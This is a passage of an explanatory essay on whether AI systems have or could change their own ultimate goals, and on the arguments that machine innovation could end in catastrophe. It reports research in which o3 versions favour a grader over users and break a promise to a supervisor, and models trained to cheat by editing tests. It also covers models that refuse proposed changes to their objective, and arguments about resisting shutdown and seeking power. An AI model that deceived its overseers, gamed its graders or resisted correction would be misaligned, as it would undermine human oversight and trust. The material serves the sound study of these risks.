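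To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and the other copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs in which the model uses double quotation marks, the measure is

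gap = R(grader wants double, leadership wants single) − R(grader wants single, leadership wants double)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over users' preferences. The documents have to describe a conflict between the two, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may treat it as what users like too. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because models often recognise such statements as a test.

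They applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. The models' choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

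| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader wanted honesty. In one run the researchers chose as an illustration, the model noted in its written reasoning that the leadership demanded honesty, then reasoned that the grader would fail an unfinished task and broke the promise.

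The method also detected a difference between ordinary models and versions that Redwood Research, a safety group, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for an ordinary open model from OpenAI and 86 points for the version that cheated. The increase was smaller for a Kimi model, from 2 points to 15.

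The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They don't show how the version that OpenAI released behaves. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues checked whether the trend arose because later versions absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither adequately explained it.

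Reward-seeking may be harder to fix than the CoinRun agent's mistake. Developers can fix that mistake by moving the coin during training, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will also score perfectly on every new example they add.

The measure can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or for some other reason, such as to avoid being changed. The model did choose the means in these tests, including the broken promise.

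### Preferences that no one put there on purpose

Another way to look for unspecified goals is to ask models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented these in pairs to 23 language models, which had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would look like indifference. Then they gave every outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, choosing the numbers that best fitted the formula

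P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Here Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a difference into a probability. The probability is 50% when the averages are equal and about 84% when they differ by the square root in the denominator.

Larger models fitted the formula better. A model has circular preferences if it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

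Mazeika and colleagues calculated, from choices about different numbers of lives, that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models had more similar preferences, which the researchers attribute to training on much the same text.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenges the result on nationalities. When GPT-4o could choose a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives equally regardless of country, so the forced choice may have created the ranking. But Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such a bias when asked directly, so the neutral answer may just be what it has learned to say.

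*Style over Story* (2025) cites evidence that small changes in phrasing can substantially alter a model's answers, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) averages over five phrasings to reduce this effect. However, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that when a model chooses between investments, the order of its preferences stays fairly stable across phrasings, though their strength does not. If the same holds for choices about lives, a clear ranking deserves more trust than a ratio such as ten to one.

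Even a stable ranking may not influence what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the measurements with seven newer models, and the fitted values predicted 94% of the choices they had held back for testing. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. The models had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

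Other language models compared the pieces without knowing what the sponsor had promised. They preferred the piece written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the only difference was an appeal to try hard, they preferred the piece written after the appeal 76.8% of the time. The models wrote worse when promised a harmful outcome than when promised none. They could therefore vary the quality of their work and responded to some consequences, but their own rankings of the outcomes had no detectable effect.

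This is strong evidence against treating a ranking as a goal, because a goal should affect what a machine does. The rankings may still have an effect in other settings. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and which requests they refused. Preferences about whose lives matter most would be candidates for ultimate goals if they reliably guided action, but so far the evidence is mainly about how models answer questions.

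### Three meanings of "its own goal"

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *How to Count AIs* that AI systems already pursue their own goals. They mean that these goals differ from those of the makers and users, and that they arise from a mixture of training, prompts and stored memories that no person fully controls. They think the law should be able to penalise a system by obstructing its goals if doing so would change its behaviour, whether or not the system is conscious.

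"Its own goal" could instead mean a goal that people did not cause. No goal in this section meets that standard, because people wrote the text that the models learned from, designed the graders and put the coin at the end of the level. Human goals would not meet a similar standard either, since upbringing and evolution help cause them.

The phrase could also mean a goal that people did not intend, which is close to what Arbel and colleagues mean. The CoinRun agent had such a goal, and so did the late version of o3 if it was pursuing the grader's approval. Eko's bowling is a borderline case, because the MIT team didn't plan it but did want the agents to find something to do. o3 broke a promise that it believed its developers wanted it to keep. An unintended goal of that kind can be dangerous even if the machine never chose it.

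In the most demanding sense, a machine's own goal is one it endorses, meaning it has considered the goal and would keep it. The juggling agent questioned whether its catches were real, but not whether juggling was worth doing. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models disliked imagined futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This looks a little like endorsement, but the finding comes from the same forced choices, and the researchers say it does not show that today's models actively resist such changes. Even resistance would not prove endorsement, because a machine might protect a goal it has never examined.

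A machine can have an ultimate goal that nobody specified without being fully autonomous, because full autonomy requires the machine to decide on that goal itself. The CoinRun agent ran to the right because the coin had been there in training, and it had no way to evaluate whether the coin was what mattered.

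## Whether a machine could change its ultimate goal

A machine far more capable than the CoinRun agent might understand its own design and how it came to have its ultimate goal, and be able to change that goal. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others argue that such a machine would normally leave the goal unchanged.

### Why a rational machine would keep its goal

*Preference stability*, an article on the website LessWrong, illustrates the argument with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. He would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he expects more people would die if he took it.

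Totschnig calls this reasoning the finality argument. In steps, it goes like this:

1. A rational agent judges every action, including a change to itself, by the ultimate goal it has at the time.
2. An agent that gives up a goal will usually achieve less of it.
3. No goal ranks above the ultimate goal, so nothing else could justify the loss.
4. Therefore a rational agent will keep its ultimate goal.

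The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot that values only winning at chess. Someone wants to change it so that it values checkers too. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the robot will play 1,000 games next year and win 90% of them, whichever game it plays, and that the change would make it divide its time equally. Its options are:

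- Keep the goal: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 chess wins
- Accept the change: 500 × 0.9 = 450 chess wins, plus 450 checkers wins

The robot has to decide before the change, while it still places no value on checkers wins. It therefore compares 900 wins that it values with 450, and resists the change. A robot that already valued both games equally would expect 900 such wins either way and would have no reason to object.

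### The exceptions

Omohundro accepts that a threat can reverse this result. Suppose the owner will unplug the robot for the year with probability p if it refuses. Refusing is then worth 900 × (1 − p) chess wins, which is less than the 450 from agreeing whenever p is above one half. A robot that expects to be unplugged if it refuses will therefore agree to the change, and will really value checkers from then on.

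Bostrom lists four reasons an agent might have for changing its ultimate goal on purpose:

- Others can see its goals and will cooperate only if they like what they see.
- Others have preferences about its goals, which it wants to satisfy or frustrate.
- One of its ultimate goals concerns its own goals, such as a goal to become compassionate.
- Part of the goal takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter, so the agent deletes it.

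Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the first of these in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward for helping it. She expects it to break the promise, because it would gain nothing by rewarding her after she has helped, so she refuses. If the AI visibly rewrites its goal so that breaking a promise counts as a serious loss, Alice can trust it, and it achieves more of what it originally wanted. An AI much more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to do this. But Miller and colleagues think an AI in fierce competition with equals might give up almost all of its original goal, a little at a time, to survive.

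A rational agent can therefore change its ultimate goal, and in some conditions could change it beyond recognition, but this still falls short of full autonomy. The chess robot takes up checkers because its owner threatened it, and it uses its old goal to decide that giving in is worthwhile.

The finality argument also risks being true by definition. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) recalls the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asking why a superintelligent machine that maximises paperclips couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that the goal of such a machine must have been to maximise paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable, unconditional ultimate goals are possible.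 If every apparent change of goal is taken as proof that the real goal was something else, no such change can count against the finality argument, and nobody can use the argument to predict whether a particular machine will go on making paperclips.

### Two objections that Totschnig sets aside

Totschnig thinks that the finality argument is wrong, but he begins with two objections that he finds inconclusive.

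People sometimes change their ultimate goals, so perhaps machines could too. A woman who has worked for a political cause for years may give it up and devote herself to her family. Skeptics reply that evolution and society have left people with a muddle of competing drives, none of which was ever truly ultimate, whereas engineers could give a machine a single, well-defined goal. Totschnig grants that some people's drives are probably muddled in this way, but he doesn't think this explains every such change.

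Willingness to reconsider one's goals also looks like a sign of intelligence, and anyone who wanted to turn the universe into paperclips would seem mad. Bostrom would answer that a machine need not share human ideas of what is absurd. Totschnig accepts the warning against projecting human traits onto machines. But people know only one kind of advanced intelligence, their own, so they can't easily tell which of its features are peculiarly human. Segerdahl (2022), who discusses Totschnig's paper on a university ethics blog, thinks the debate has become a search for the right human self-image to project onto future AI, and asks whether that search makes sense.

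Totschnig himself objects to the finality argument's assumption that an agent's ultimate goal is separate from its beliefs about the world. He argues that an agent's beliefs affect both what its goal means and whether it considers the goal valid.

### What the goal means

Totschnig borrows his first example from the philosopher Steve Petersen. Suppose a superintelligent machine is about to turn all the paper in the world, and everyone who might use it, into paperclips. The results would look like paperclips, but nobody could clip anything with them. If the machine concludes that such objects are not paperclips, it will stop long before it has used up the universe.

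The machine's makers could try to avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a size. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on other terms, and ultimately on scientific theories. Even the definition of the metre refers to light, a vacuum and the second. If a theory turns out to be wrong, someone has to reinterpret or abandon the goals that use its terms.

The example of phlogiston shows how this might happen. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, and that air full of it could no longer support a flame or an animal. Suppose one of them had told a machine to keep the air in a mine free of phlogiston. A machine that knew modern chemistry might conclude that it had nothing to do, because phlogiston doesn't exist. Or it might ventilate the mine, which is what the chemist would have asked for if he had known about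 oxygen. Totschnig compares this choice to the dispute over how judges should read an old constitution.

### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats the same problem mathematically. An ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its model and its goal no longer has a clear meaning. He imagines a machine that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. If its makers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, and it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what it is supposed to control.

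Let U(i) be the value of state i in the old model. De Blanc looks for a translation φ(i | j), the probability that state j in the new model corresponds to state i in the old one. The value of a new state is then

U_new(j) = φ(1 | j) × U(1) + φ(2 | j) × U(2) + … + φ(n | j) × U(n)

To find φ, a program searches for a pair of translations, φ and one in the opposite direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. For example, it translates a state of the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the effect of a step to the left, and translates the result back. The closer this result is to the new model's own prediction, the better the pair. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

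De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best translation was:

| New square | Corresponding old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
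| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old square 4 had a value of 1 and the others 0, so now only square 5 has a value of 1. The agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

The translation looks less obvious with a different goal. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on old square 3. By the same table, new square 4 is worth 1 and new square 3 about 0.5, so the agent goes to new square 4. That is correct if its designer meant "one step from the right-hand end" but wrong if she meant "third from the left". Both descriptions fit the same square in the old corridor, so she never had to say which she meant.

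De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. Even in the corridor example, the program settled on several different translations, and he kept the best from ten runs. A designer could avoid such crises by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world itself, and an agent might learn to manipulate the readings.

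### Reinterpreting a goal and choosing one

Totschnig argues that this kind of reinterpretation amounts in practice to full autonomy. Nobody can predict how a superhuman machine will come to understand the world, so nobody can predict how it will interpret its instructions. The machine will determine what its goal is, even if the wording never changes.

But a machine can be unpredictable without choosing its goal. A ship's captain with orders to catch fish will stop hunting whales once he learns that they are mammals. His goal is the same, but he better understands what it covers. De Blanc's program likewise picks the translation that makes the two models agree, without evaluating which goal would be better to have. Bostrom treats such a change as a way for the agent to apply its old goal to its new model of the world.

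The agent that wanted old square 3 is a harder case, because no further fact about the corridor could determine which reading it should adopt. It would not be setting its own goal if it asked the designer or tossed a coin. Picking the reading it considered more worthwhile would count as setting its own goal, at least to a small extent, but then it would need some standard of what is worthwhile. Totschnig's first claim therefore gives people good reason to doubt that they can control a machine by wording its goal carefully, but it doesn't show that the machine would be autonomous.

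### Whether the goal is valid

The second claim is meant to supply the standard. Totschnig writes that a general AI would understand goals in general as well as its own, and would know that a goal has force only because of some value or principle behind it. Without one, the goal is "irrelevant and moot". The machine would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. Totschnig considers four theories of where values come from: the objective world, reason, evolution, and the agent's own will. He expects a general AI to change its original goal under all four.

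The main reply is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012. He claims that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any ultimate goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. David Hume's view that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire lends the thesis some support. If Hume was right, a machine could believe that its goal was unjustified and still pursue it.

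Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because an agent might have a desire strong enough to override any belief. He also considers Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain normally, but is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. This man would rather face agony on a Tuesday than a slight ache on a Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at making plans. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) draws the practical lesson that good goals won't appear automatically as a system gets smarter, so its designers have to build them in.

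Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that a superintelligent machine would be able to reflect on its goals. Häggström replied that moral insight might not change those goals, and his reply applies to Totschnig as well. A machine that cares only about winning at Go could realise that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and still not care. To be sure that it would care, one has to accept three disputed doctrines: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them will act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true, but he accepts that most of his own argument fails if they are.

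Totschnig needs something like the third doctrine, and he doesn't argue for it. He shows that a general AI would understand what it is for a goal to be justified. It doesn't follow that the AI would drop an unjustified goal. A historian can understand exactly why eighteenth-century gentlemen thought an insult obliged them to fight a duel without feeling any such obligation herself.

Totschnig's account of values raises another difficulty. If a machine stops making paperclips because they don't serve a higher value, then making paperclips was only an instrumental goal, and serving the higher value was its ultimate goal. If the machine can't change that higher value, it isn't fully autonomous by Totschnig's definition. If it can, it must either judge the value by a further standard or change it without one. People who reconsider their deepest values face the same regress, so this is a problem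 for full autonomy in general, not just for machines.

Still, the orthogonality thesis is only about which machines are possible. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) stresses that Bostrom supposes only that a machine could have stable, overriding ultimate goals. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models are different because they absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge. He adds that a mind without such values would have no way to tell which of countless possibilities deserved attention. If he is right, some combinations of intelligence and goal may be impractical to build. That would make a machine devoted only to making paperclips less likely, but it wouldn't show that a machine with human values would ever revise them.

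### Machines that reason imperfectly

Dennis (2020) disputes the first premise of the finality argument in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig in the same journal. No real machine has a perfect model of the world or the time to evaluate every action. Many will settle for an action that is good enough, or avoid a risky one even if its expected value is higher. As a result, some could change their own goals, by mistake or deliberately. The chess robot might install a faster search program without realising that the program also changes what counts as a win.

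Dennis also doubts that a machine has to be able to change its goal to be fully autonomous. She imagines a machine with the fixed purpose of serving humanity, which makes paperclips until there are enough and then turns to something more useful. Totschnig would say that it lacks full autonomy because its highest purpose never changes. Dennis replies that most people would call such a flexible machine autonomous, and that philosophers haven't settled what the word means. Even so, people chose the purpose that all her machine's work serves.

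An experiment with current models gives a little evidence about how stable their values are. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions, starting from a blank page. In a third of the 54 runs, he told them that they had no assigned goal and could do whatever they liked with the tools. All six models wrote honesty, clarity and curiosity into their instructions. The wording kept changing, but these values remained, even in one run with more than 100 rewrites. Both Claude models always eventually decided to stop, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs.

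This is what we would expect if the finality argument were right, but also if the models were repeating what training had made them likely to write, with no concern for preserving anything. The models could change only their instructions, not the numbers fixed in training. Stroganov also measured what the instructions contained rather than how the models behaved.

### Goals as descriptions

In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram (2017) doubts that machines have goals inside them. People can say that a falling rock follows a law of motion, or that it has the "goal" of reaching a state of lower energy. They can describe a machine or a brain either way too, and they tend to talk about goals when the rules are complicated and the goals are simple. Wolfram expects future machines to behave in ways that people can't foresee, but thinks people will choose whether to describe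 this behavior in terms of goals. He also says that deciding what we ultimately want is the main thing people do that can't meaningfully be automated.

These views are hard to combine. If goals are only a convenient way to describe brains as well as machines, then people don't decide what they ultimately want in any deeper sense than machines do. Treating goals as a convenient description also doesn't make machines any safer. If the most accurate short description of a robot is that it prevents people from changing its goal, they will have trouble changing it, whether or not the goal is "really" there. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) notes that philosophers still disagree about whether today's most advanced systems are agents.

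### Wanting to have a desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons are distinguished by having desires about their own desires. In his example, two addicts crave a drug. One hates the craving and wants it to stop controlling him, so he acts against his own will when he gives in. The other takes the drug without ever caring which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt calls such a creature a "wanton" because he has no will of his own in the matter.

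The chess robot seems to pass this test, because it wants to go on wanting to win at chess. But it wants this only because it will then win more games, and it has no view on whether chess is worth caring about. An agent whose ultimate goal is to become compassionate, one of Bostrom's exceptions, is closer to what Frankfurt had in mind.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just one more desire, and that it isn't clear why it should count as what the whole person wants. The objection is stronger for machines, because engineers could install both desires at once.

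In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained copies of five open models on 1,200 short exchanges about what the model means by "I". One version taught the models that "I" refers to their objective, and that they end when nothing pursues that objective any more. The training text contained no wishes or value judgements. Afterwards, in imagined situations where a maintainer proposed to replace the objective, the models refused 8 percentage points more often than before. They also agreed in 95% of answers to be shut down if an identical deployment took over their work, compared with 47% for models without this training.

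This matches Bostrom's suggestion that, for software that can copy itself, keeping the same goal may matter more than the survival of any one copy. The models only answered hypothetical questions, and the effect on refusals was the smallest of the five Hao and Ho measured for different ideas of the self. But the result shows that a model's attachment to its goal can come from sentences that other people wrote, so a model's statement that it identifies with its goal doesn't show that it chose the goal.

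### A body to maintain

The enactive school, which grew out of the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, traces goals to being alive. Heylighen's reasoning is much the same. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts, a process called autopoiesis (Greek for "self-production"), and it dies if the process stops. Some things are therefore good or bad for it regardless of what anyone else thinks. Evolution has given it inner signals that stand in for the threat of death, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. A river, which is not alive, does nothing to find more water when it is drying up.

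Heylighen argues that, by this standard, a language model has no goals of its own. It produces text for people, takes its aims from their prompts, and has no body that will fail if it answers badly. He concludes that it has no urge to survive or dominate. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly contrasts human needs, which are biological, with those of AI agents, which developers will define.

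The o3 results make the claim about prompts look too simple, because the model's tendency to side with its grader came from training, not from a user's request. Maintaining a body also can't be enough for full autonomy, because a bacterium that swims towards sugar keeps itself alive but can't consider whether to go on doing so. The enactive school may have explained how anything comes to matter to a creature, but that doesn't explain how the creature could decide what should matter.

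### Candidate conditions for full autonomy

| Condition | Who requires it | Whether any present system meets it |
|---|---|---|
| It acts towards a goal without step-by-step guidance | Engineers, who mean operational autonomy | Yes, many AI agents do |
| It understands the world in general, including itself and the nature of goals | Totschnig | Partly. Language models can discuss all of these, but people disagree about how much they understand |
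| It can change its ultimate goal by its own decision | Totschnig; Dennis doubts that this is necessary | Nobody has shown this. Training can change a model's goals, but developers control the training |
| It asks whether its goal is valid and drops it if not | Totschnig | Nobody has shown this, even for the agents on the MIT island |
| It cares which of its desires guide it | Frankfurt | Nobody has shown this. Models can express such attitudes, but training can install them |
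| It maintains a body that would otherwise fall apart | The enactive school and Heylighen | No |
| It has a will that is more than mechanism | Samuel | No, and it is disputed whether people do |
| Its first standards came from nobody and nothing else | Critics who say that a machine's goals always belong to its makers | No, but no person meets this condition either |

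## How independent innovation could lead to catastrophe, and what might prevent it

No machine has yet shown full autonomy, but the argument that machine innovation could end in catastrophe doesn't depend on it:

1. Machines will find plans and inventions that people did not foresee.
2. People will not be able to judge all of them in time.
3. People will give machines decisions with large effects, or machines will take them.
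4. Some machines will act on goals that people would reject.
5. Therefore an irreversible disaster is possible.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves humanity able to recover, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, for example because everyone is dead or lives under a dictatorship that nobody can remove. People usually make technology safer by studying accidents, as engineers did with airliners, but nobody could use the lessons of an existential disaster.

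Few people would deny that such a disaster is possible, so most of the disagreement is about how likely it is. Modest disagreements about each of the four premises can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. If each premise has a 50% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%.

### A badly stated goal is enough

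A goal that people would reject may be one they stated themselves. Wiener retells W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, a talisman that grants wishes. Its new owner wishes for £200. Soon an official arrives from the factory where his son works, tells him that the machinery has killed his son, and gives him £200 as consolation. The man got what he asked for, but he had not thought to add that he wanted his son to live.

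Understanding AI recounts Bostrom's example of an AI that people ask to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The AI turns the solar system into material for computing so it can apply as much computing power as possible to the problem.

Finding a proof might not make such a machine stop. Suppose it scores 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, and it is 99.9% sure that its proof is correct. If turning a planet into a computer to check the proof would raise this to 99.99%, the machine's expected score would rise by 0.0009, and losing the planet would not lower it. Its designers could subtract a penalty c for each unit of computing, so that it would stop when the next unit would add less than c, but this approach protects only the things they thought to include in the penalties.

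Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026 without destroying the solar system, which is some evidence against the idea that a capable machine will take every request so literally. Language models have learned from their training text that people who ask for a proof also want to stay alive. However, a machine can recognize what people want and still do something else, as o3 did when it broke its promise after noting that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty.

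### Why very different goals could lead to the same conflict

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that machines with different ultimate goals would share many instrumental ones, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Whether a machine's goal is to cure a disease, win at chess or count sand, it can usually do more if it keeps running, keeps its goal, and has more money and computing power. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. On this view, a machine could resist being switched off even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

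Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified case, a machine can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to come top, so staying on is the best choice for three goals out of four. If the machine could choose among 99 outcomes by staying on, that would be the best choice for 99 goals out of 100.

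But developers don't pick goals at random, and the theorem concerns machines that pursue their goals perfectly. Training might produce a machine that doesn't resist being switched off, and a machine whose only goal is to finish today's translation would gain little from acquiring power. Instrumental convergence is more worrying in machines with large, long-term goals and few limits on how they pursue them. "Make this company as profitable as possible" is such a goal, and many owners would like a machine that could pursue it.

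### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, gave the best-known argument that machines could get far ahead of people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

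Whether there would be an explosion depends on two rates. Suppose that each generation of machines does research s times as fast as the one before, and that each improvement takes d times as much work as the last. If the first improvement takes T months, improvement number n takes

T × (d/s)^(n−1)

With invented values of 12 months for T, 2 for s and 1.5 for d, the improvements take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, and their total stays below 48 months however many there are. Physical limits would stop the process at some point. If d is 3 instead, the improvements take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though each machine is twice as fast as the last. Good's conclusion requires d to stay below s for long enough, and he did not show that it would.

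Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Five years earlier, Wiener had given a reason to doubt that such a machine would be docile: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." His comparison with slaves is weak support, because slaves had purposes of their own before anyone enslaved them. A simpler reason to think he was right is that a completely subservient machine will carry out an order even when it knows the order is a mistake. A machine that refuses such orders is more useful, but its owners have to trust its judgement about what counts as a mistake.

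### When the invention itself is the danger

An invention can also be dangerous whatever the inventor's goals. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

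Nuclear weapons require materials that are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered an easy way to release the same energy with common materials. The physicists would have meant no harm, but out of billions of people, a few would have used the discovery to destroy cities. He hypothesises that technology will eventually reach a point like this. Civilisation would then almost certainly be devastated unless governments had become much better at preventing individual attacks and at cooperating with each other.

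If each invention has a one in a million chance of being a black ball, the chance of at least one is about 1% for 10,000 inventions and 63% for a million. Machines that invented a hundred times as fast as people would reach a million inventions a hundred times sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences.

The best objection is that inventions also provide defences, such as vaccines, so each new one should become less dangerous as people learn more. Nielsen (2024) writes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that deeper understanding gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. Whether faster invention is safer overall depends on which power people gain first. Even a perfectly obedient machine could discover a catastrophic technology while honestly answering a scientist's question.

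### How far success in mathematics carries over

Machines already find things nobody foresaw, but mostly where computers can easily test the results. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 AI Snake Oil essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each version safe enough for real roads before they could collect the data to improve it. By the same reasoning, a machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still be bad at winning a war or running a government.

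Yudkowsky took the proof much more seriously. According to Understanding AI, he compared it to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is well on the way to weapons-grade.

Some dangerous skills are also easy to test. For example, a machine looking for flaws in software can often tell quickly whether it has found one. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, writes that AI systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure in autumn 2026. The fact that machines have succeeded in a narrow range of tasks is therefore less reassuring about hacking than about politics.

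Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, finds it odd that some leaders expect AI to solve the world's problems in ways people never thought of, yet don't expect it to escape the controls people devise. "You can't have the benefits of both and the drawbacks of neither," she says in TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*.

### Judging a plan without understanding it

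People may be able to judge a machine's plan without understanding it if they can state exactly what it must do. Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof before anyone fully understood it. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains, people only had to confirm that the computer had checked the right statement, and the hypothesis fits on one line. But nobody can write down everything that a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals must avoid doing. A list of requirements would help, but people could leave out something so obvious to them that they never think to mention it, just as the man with the monkey's paw would not have listed his son's safety.

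Another possibility is to use AI to monitor AI, as Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, suggests. He would also use well-behaved systems to stay ahead of badly behaved ones. According to thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak thinks that on the current path people will soon lose control, and that his plan would require a cap on the rate of progress that he doesn't know how to set. The plan also depends on being able to trust the monitors.

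In September, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), Ball wrote that human experts could no longer guarantee, or soon would be unable to guarantee, that the most advanced systems would not do dangerous and unpredictable things. He added that it is hard, almost by definition, to predict what something smarter than oneself will do. The chess examples suggest that the moves are hard to predict, but that the result can sometimes be predicted.

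### How quickly machines will get important decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a new technology has little effect until people adopt it, and that people adopt it slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

A more complex tool, made by the company Epic, was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It predicted sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for it.

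Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. In the meantime, they think people will remain in control and more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast change comes. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The group is most concerned with adoption by governments, armies and AI companies, and the companies can use a new model as soon as it works.

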